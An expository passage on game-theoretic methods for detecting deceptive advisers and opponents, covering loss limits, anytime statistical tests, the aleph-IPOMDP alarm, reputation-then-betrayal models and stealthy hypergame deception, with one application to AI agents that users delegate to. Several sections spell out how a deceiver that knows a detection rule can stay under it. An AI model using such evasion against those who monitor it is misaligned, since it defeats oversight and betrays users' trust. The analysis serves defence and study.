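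## Telling deception from bad luck, and deceivers who know the rule

An adviser that is wrong 10% of the time by mistake will probably continue at that rate, and its advice is still worth following. An adviser that has deceived the player 10% of the time may be preparing a much larger betrayal. A loss limit depends only on how much the player has lost, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. A better trigger would respond to deception but not to bad luck, and would work even against a deceiver that knows the rule and plans around it.

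### Losses measured from the peak

Suppose a player of the advice game uses the −16 rule, and the adviser gives 50 honest recommendations before deceiving the player in every round. The player's total is 100 when the deception starts. After 14 deceptions it is −12, which is still above the limit. The 15th takes it to −20, and the player stops. The total never fell below the bound of −22, but the player has lost 120 points since round 50.

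If the game is zero-sum, the deceiver's net gain is 20, less than the 22 it could have taken near the start. Waiting is worthwhile only if the deceiver also earns something from honest advice, such as a commission.

The player can protect its earlier gains by measuring losses from the highest total it has reached. If it stops once its total is 16 below that peak, the patient deceiver can deceive it only twice. The player keeps 84, which is 104 more than under the original rule.

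The drawback is a much higher risk of false alarms. Under the original rule, an honest adviser who errs 5% of the time rarely triggers the switch, because the player's growing total absorbs later errors. Under the peak rule, this cushion never builds up. Let *d* be the gap between the peak and the current total. Good advice reduces the gap by 2, though never below zero, and an error increases it by 8. The chance *s* of getting through *n* more rounds without a switch is then

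*s*ₙ(*d*) = 0.95 × *s*ₙ₋₁(max(*d* − 2, 0)) + 0.05 × *s*ₙ₋₁(*d* + 8)

where *s* is zero for any gap of 16 or more, and *s*₀ is 1 for smaller gaps. Working up from *n* = 0 gives *s*₁₀₀(0) = 0.748, so the chance of a false alarm within 100 rounds is 25.2%. The player's average total falls from about 149 to about 131. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of a false alarm is 95%, and the average total is about 484 instead of 1,489.

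A wider limit reduces false alarms. If the player stops at 24 below the peak, the patient deceiver takes 24 and leaves the player with 76, while the chance of a false alarm in 100 rounds falls to 2.5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of a false alarm is still 24%, and the player would need a limit of 32 to bring it down to about 3%.

No fixed limit solves the problem for a game of unlimited length. If a rule makes the player stop for good after *m* bad recommendations in a row, however good the earlier record, a false alarm is certain eventually, because an honest adviser has a 0.05ᵐ chance of making *m* errors in a row in each block of *m* rounds. To avoid this, a rule has to tolerate longer runs of bad advice from advisers with good records, and a patient deceiver can exploit that tolerance.

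A deceiver who knows the peak rule can also avoid triggering it. If it deceives the player every fifth round, the player gains 8 from four honest recommendations and then loses 8. The gap never exceeds 8, so the player follows the advice indefinitely and earns nothing overall. The player does no worse than by refusing the advice, but misses the 2 a round that honest advice would have brought.

### Tests that run as long as the game does

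A player could instead use a statistical test to decide whether an honest adviser would plausibly have made so many errors. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be used once. A player who repeats it after every round has many chances of a false alarm, so the overall risk is much higher than 5%.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a test that stays valid however often the player checks it. The player starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each round against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bets do not make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the player's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Lundberg's inequality, which bounded the false alarms of the −16 rule, follows from the same reasoning.

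Their test checks whether the players of a repeated game are in equilibrium. Payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *X* is the payoff a player received minus what another action would have earned. After each round, the observer multiplies its wealth by 1 − λ*X*, where λ is the size of the bet. In equilibrium no other action is better on average, so the observer's wealth isn't expected to grow. The observer runs one bet for every action of every player and raises the threshold for rejecting equilibrium in proportion to the number of bets. It also averages over many values of λ because it doesn't know in advance how large a deviation to expect.

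In the advice game, the bet would be that following the advice is worse than refusing it. Good advice multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.2λ, and bad advice multiplies it by 1 + 0.8λ. If the adviser always deceives and λ = 1, the wealth passes 100 after eight rounds.

Small deviations take far longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues prove that if another action would have earned η more per round, the expected detection time is at most about 1/η² times a factor that grows slowly as η shrinks. In simulations of a soccer game and a chase on a grid, halving the deviation roughly quadrupled the detection time.

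A deceiver who knows the test can exploit this by deceiving less often. If it deceives 30% of the time, the player loses 1 a round on average, and the test needs about 160 rounds to reach a wealth of 100, even with the best choice of λ. If it deceives 25% of the time, the player loses only 0.5 a round, but detection takes about 620 rounds, so the total loss rises from about 160 to about 310. The −16 rule would stop either adviser before the player had lost more than 22, so a player who adopts a test should also keep the loss limit.

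The test also requires the observer to know what the other actions would have earned. The results on detection time assume that the deviation stays the same from round to round, but a deceiver can vary it.

### Why a good record can hide a deceiver

In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players use similar tests to decide when to punish. They agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities but can see only the actions taken, so they can't be sure whether anyone has broken the agreement. They cooperate until the evidence against someone passes a threshold, then punish permanently.

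The evidence against a player is a running product. Each round multiplies it by

(estimated probability of the action taken) / (agreed probability of that action)

The estimate comes from the player's earlier actions, plus one imaginary observation of each possible action. Suppose the player of the advice game expects an honest adviser to be wrong 5% of the time, and refuses all further advice once the evidence reaches 100. Such an adviser has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering a false alarm. An adviser who deceives from the start multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.05 = 10 in the first round and by 0.667/0.05 = 13.3 in the second. This brings the evidence to about 133, so the player stops taking advice after two rounds.

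This test does badly against the patient deceiver. After 50 honest rounds the evidence has fallen to about 0.25, and the estimated probability of bad advice is only 1/52. The first deceptions therefore look like rare errors, and the player stops only at the 11th, when its total has dropped from 100 to 12. Capitaine and colleagues point out this weakness. Their guarantee of detection covers only players who deviate in the same way throughout.

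The test also reacts to advice that is too good. An adviser who made no errors would trigger the switch after 193 rounds, since someone with a 5% error rate would almost never go that long without one. A player who cares only about bad advice should use a one-sided version.

In their second method, Capitaine and colleagues divide the game into batches and test each one separately. A good record in earlier batches no longer protects a deceiver, and the threat of punishment works against deviations of any kind. However, each new batch brings another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the player reviews the advice every 20 rounds and stops for good if a batch contains four or more bad recommendations. An honest adviser who errs 5% of the time has a 1.6% chance of failing a given batch, but a 7.7% chance of failing at least one over 100 rounds and a 55% chance over 1,000. Like Radner's reviews,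 these tests come only at the end of each batch, when a deceiver may already have taken 160. The player can avoid the wait by stopping at the fourth bad recommendation in a batch, which doesn't change the rate of false alarms.

The table compares how the rules perform against an adviser who is honest for 50 rounds and then always deceives. The last two columns instead cover an honest adviser who errs 5% of the time.

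| Rule for stopping | Deceptions before the player stops | Player's final total | False alarms in 100 rounds | False alarms in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of −16 or lower | 15 | −20 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 16 below the peak | 2 | 84 | 25% | 95% |
| 24 below the peak | 3 | 76 | 2.5% | 24% |
| Continuous test at 1% | 11 | 12 | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Four bad in a batch of 20 | 4 | 68 | 7.7% | 55% |

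The rules that stop the patient deceiver quickly also eventually reject an honest adviser. A player can accept that risk in a short game, but in a long one it would do better to refuse advice temporarily than permanently.

Slow detection also weakens punishment as a deterrent. In Capitaine and colleagues' model, a party values a payoff next round at β times the same payoff now. It will cooperate only if β^T is high enough, where T is the number of rounds detection takes. If β is 0.99 and detection takes 100 rounds, punishment matters to the party only about 37% as much as it would if it were immediate.

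### A player who cannot model its deceiver

These tests assume that the player knows how an honest party would behave. Alon and colleagues consider a player who has several possible types of opponent in mind, none of which matches the real one. Their method, ℵ-IPOMDP, adds an alarm to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, an existing planning framework in which players hold beliefs about each other's beliefs.

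Players in this framework differ in how deeply they can reason about others. A level −1 player does not model other players. A level 0 player assumes that everyone else is at level −1, a level 1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and so on. No player can model someone at its own level or above, because its model would have to contain a full model of itself. More evidence doesn't remove this limit, since the player can only use it to shift probability among the types it already considers. In the ultimatum game described earlier, the level 0 receiver therefore mistook a level 1 sender for one who made offers at random.

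The receiver can still notice that no type it knows fits what it sees. After each round, ℵ-IPOMDP applies two tests to every type in the receiver's model:

1. **Typical behaviour.** If the type's actions don't depend on earlier rounds, the player compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should have. An action with probability *F* passes if its observed frequency is within δ*F* of *F*. If the actions do depend on earlier rounds, the player simulates many sequences of actions by that type and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. The real sequence passes if it compresses about as well as the simulated ones, between their δ and 1 − δ percentiles. A sender who keeps repeating the same low offer fails because repetitive sequences compress too well.
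2. **Cumulative reward.** The player simulates how much it would have earned in total against that type. Its actual total has to lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.

When a type fails either test, the player rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the player concludes that it faces an opponent it cannot model, denoted ℵ (aleph).

The reward test matters most when the deceiver knows how the alarm works. Such a deceiver can copy a type's usual behaviour, but to profit it must at some point leave the victim with less than that type would have. The alarm can also go off when the victim earns more than expected. Alon and colleagues note that a player could turn off this part of the alarm, although unusual generosity may be the start of a trap.

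The player's response to the alarm depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, it plays minimax, which here is the same as maximin. In a game where interests partly overlap, maximin could give up the gains from cooperation, so the player uses a "grim trigger" and refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game, even when that lowers its own payoff. This is meant to deter a deceiver who can foresee the response.

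### How the alarm performed in simulations

Alon and colleagues tested the alarm in the 12-round ultimatum game. The deceptive sender still posed as a random one, but it could no longer open with a generous offer and then make only low ones. It had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender eventually repeated itself too often and set off the alarm, which ended cooperation.

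A lower ratio does not always mean the receiver earned more, since refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no alarm.

The effect also depended on what the sender wanted. One type of sender valued only what it kept above 10% of the money, and another only what it kept above 50%. A random sender gives away half the money on average, so the second type would gain nothing by imitating one faithfully, and it took part only when the alarm was lenient. The first type could still profit from a fairly accurate imitation, so it adapted to the tests and kept deceiving the receiver as long as that was profitable.

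Strict settings did the most harm when the sender really was random. Such a sender offers half the money on average whatever the receiver does, so a receiver who accepts everything earns about 6 over 12 rounds. If a false alarm makes the receiver refuse everything after round 4, it loses 4 of that 6 on average without getting better offers in return.

False alarms are likely because the receiver repeats the tests every round. Under Alon and colleagues' definition, an ω of 0.3 accepts only the middle 40% of simulated totals, so a truly random sender would fail a single check more often than not. They found that no setting was best against all three senders.

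They tried five values of δ and five of ω. The paper's text gives 50 simulated games for each combination, but the caption of the results figure gives 20. The paper also sometimes calls high values strict and sometimes low ones, although higher values are stricter by the definition of the percentiles. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the ranking of particular settings.

The second simulation used the zero-sum game in which only the row player knows which of two payoff tables applies. The row player's payoffs are below.

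| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows that table 1 applies chooses the top row, which has the higher average. A level 0 column player infers table 1 from this and plays middle, so both get 0. A level 1 row player deceives the column player by acting as if table 2 applied. The column player then chooses left and loses 4.

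A level 2 column player recognizes the row player's deception. It plays right when the row player chooses the bottom row in table 1, and so wins 2 a round. The level 1 row player can't model such an opponent, so it attributes the strange choices to chance. Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to this row player, who is now the one being deceived.

The payoffs stay hidden until the end, so only the behaviour test can set off the alarm. It did so when the column player kept making choices that a level 0 player would hardly ever make. The row player then switched to minimax, which in table 1 means choosing the top row, as a player with nothing to hide would. The column player's best reply was middle, and both players earned 0.

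The fallback worked well because the row player knew the table. A column player who must allow for both tables has weaker protection. Always playing right limits its loss to 2 a round, and no other strategy guarantees a lower limit.

### Whether permanent refusal is a believable threat

A grim trigger deters a deceiver only if the deceiver expects the player to carry it out. After a deception, both sides may prefer to start again. If the adviser in the advice game offered to deceive the player only 10% of the time from then on, the player would earn 1 a round by accepting and 0 by refusing. A player who accepts such offers cannot credibly threaten to refuse forever, and an adviser who foresees this has less reason to be honest in the first place.

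*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this problem in repeated games where an informed sender advises a receiver. The receiver can threaten never to trust a sender again after a lie, but this threat fails if the players can renegotiate, because both would rather drop it. The paper proves that the receiver's payoff then stays at least a fixed amount below the best it could get if its threats were binding. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can still sustain cooperation even when they can renegotiate.

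A player can make the threat more believable by giving up the power to renegotiate, for example by writing an automatic switch into a program or contract. But then the player also can't undo a switch triggered by a false alarm.

### Honesty in small matters before a large betrayal

So far the deceiver has chosen only when to deceive, with the same amount at stake in every round. In Sobel's 1985 model of credibility, the stakes also vary from round to round. The sender is either a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. The receiver learns after each round whether the message was true, so a lie reveals the sender as an enemy. An enemy therefore tells the truth in unimportant rounds to keep its reputation, and lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing it.

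Suppose that the player of the advice game refuses all advice after one deception, and that the adviser gains whatever the player loses. There are *n* ordinary rounds, followed by one in which every payoff is ten times as large. An adviser who deceives the player at once gains 8. One who waits gives up 2 in each ordinary round and then gains 80, so waiting is better if

80 − 2*n* > 8

which is true for any *n* below 36. A record of 35 honest recommendations therefore says little about how the adviser will behave in the important round.

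*The Confidence Game* (2026) applies this literature to people who delegate tasks to an AI agent. The agent earns something each time the user delegates to it, so it has to weigh immediate reward against its future reputation.

A fully rational receiver would foresee the betrayal. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) explains why real receivers may not. In its model, each player knows only how others behave on average across a group of situations, and adopts the simplest theory that fits. These averages are correct, but they don't distinguish small matters from large ones. Ettinger and Jehiel relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

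For example, suppose half of all advisers are always honest, and the other half give nine honest recommendations and then deceive the player in the tenth round, which matters most. A player with coarse knowledge knows only that dishonest advisers deceive 10% of the time. After nine honest rounds, it puts the probability that the adviser is dishonest at

0.9⁹ / (0.9⁹ + 1) = 28%

It therefore estimates a 2.8% chance of deception in the tenth round, below the break-even probability of 20%, and follows the advice. The real chance is 50%, because both kinds of adviser behave identically in the first nine rounds. Following the advice loses 3 on average at ordinary stakes, and 30 at ten times those stakes.

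An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Towards a theory of deception*, shows that coarse knowledge can make a reputation valuable even in zero-sum games, where it would be useless to fully rational players.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested the idea on people. Some senders were benevolent and others malevolent, and one "key" period counted for more than the rest. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than any other strategy they used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in the key period. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, but not the fully rational equilibrium.

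To guard against a betrayal like this, the player needs to limit its stake in each round as well as its total loss. It could risk no more than 8 plus whatever the adviser has earned for it so far. If the adviser gains only what the player loses, the adviser can never come out more than 8 ahead, no matter when it deceives the player, so it has nothing to gain by waiting.

Under this limit, the player can still build up trust quickly. The player gains a quarter of the amount at risk each time the advice is honest, so it can raise its stake by 25% a round and reach ten times the ordinary stakes after 11 honest rounds. But a single honest error at the full stake would lose the player all its gains, so a player who expects occasional errors should risk less than the limit allows.

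The limit doesn't remove the adviser's motive to wait if the adviser gains more from a betrayal than the player loses, as when a competitor pays for it. The player also can't always choose its stake. Someone selling their only house can't test the agent by selling a small part of it first, so they may need a second opinion instead.

### Misleading early moves in repeated security games

An opponent may also deceive by accepting a small loss at first. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider a defender who has to infer an attacker's aims from earlier attacks. The attacker can start by hitting a less attractive target so that the defender later guards the wrong places.

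They computed equilibria for randomly generated games of two or three rounds and averaged each result over 220 games. Attackers were most likely to mislead the defender when the defender was fairly unsure of their aims, since it is hard to change the mind of someone who is nearly certain. They misled the defender more often when there were more targets, and less often when the defender had enough guards to protect most of them. They were also somewhat more likely to mislead the defender in the first round of a three-round game than in the first round of a two-round game, because they had longer to profit from it.

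A defender who took each attack as the attacker's real first choice lost heavily to a deceptive attacker, while a defender who allowed for deception avoided most of this loss. Both updated their beliefs by the same rule of probability, so the difference came from what they assumed about the attacker's motives. The more careful calculation is slow, though, taking more than 24 minutes for three-round games with only five targets.

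Deception is not always worthwhile for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a simple game with two targets, two types of attacker and one guard has an equilibrium in which the attacker never misleads the defender. In this version, the defender announces its guarding probabilities before each attack and does not choose among announcements at random.

### Deception that fits the victim's beliefs

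An alarm that responds to unusual behaviour won't catch a deceiver who does only what the victim expects. Gharesifard and Cortés (2011), in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, worked out when a deceiver can achieve its aim this way. A hypergame is a game that the players see differently. In theirs, the deceiver knows how the victim, whom they call the mark, sees the game, but the mark may be wrong about which outcomes the deceiver prefers.

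The players take turns, and the mark learns from what the deceiver does. If the deceiver changes the outcome from *x* to *y*, the mark concludes that the deceiver prefers *y* to *x*. If the mark had previously ranked *x* above *y* in its estimate of the deceiver's preferences, it swaps the two. This is a sensible way to learn from a rational opponent, but the deceiver may make a move it doesn't like to create a false impression.

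The deceiver wants the mark to give up a move that would benefit the mark. To do this, it has to convince the mark that its response would leave the mark worse off than before. A sequence of moves is stealthy if every move before the last agrees with what the mark already believes. Only the last move surprises the mark, and by then the deception has already succeeded.

Suppose a shop is thinking of opening on Sundays because it believes its rival would rather stay closed than compete. The rival behaves as expected for months. When the shop tries opening one Sunday, the rival opens too, at a loss. The shop concludes that its rival likes Sunday trading and drops the plan.

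Gharesifard and Cortés prove that a stealthy sequence exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- The deceiver has an answer to the mark's move that would leave the mark worse off than if it had not moved.
- Through moves the mark expects, the game can reach a position from which the deceiver can give that answer and so change the mark's ranking in the necessary way.

The deceiver can't always be sure of success, because the mark's choices may take the game elsewhere. Gharesifard and Cortés give a procedure for choosing a route, which the deceiver recalculates whenever the mark departs from it. In an example with 50 possible outcomes, the deceiver found a route of four moves followed by the surprise, and estimated its probability of success at 0.52.

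A typical-behaviour test would detect nothing wrong until the last move, and the mark would then treat that move as information about the deceiver's preferences. A loss limit may not help either, because the shop loses only a little on one Sunday and most of the damage is forgone profit, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

A cap on the worst-case loss holds whether or not the player notices the deception. Li and Huang prove that the limit on their program's expected loss per hand holds even against an opponent who knows the program's current strategy and everything it has recorded about the game. The limit protects the player from being drawn into a strategy with large expected losses, but it can't recover gains that a deceiver has persuaded the player not to seek.
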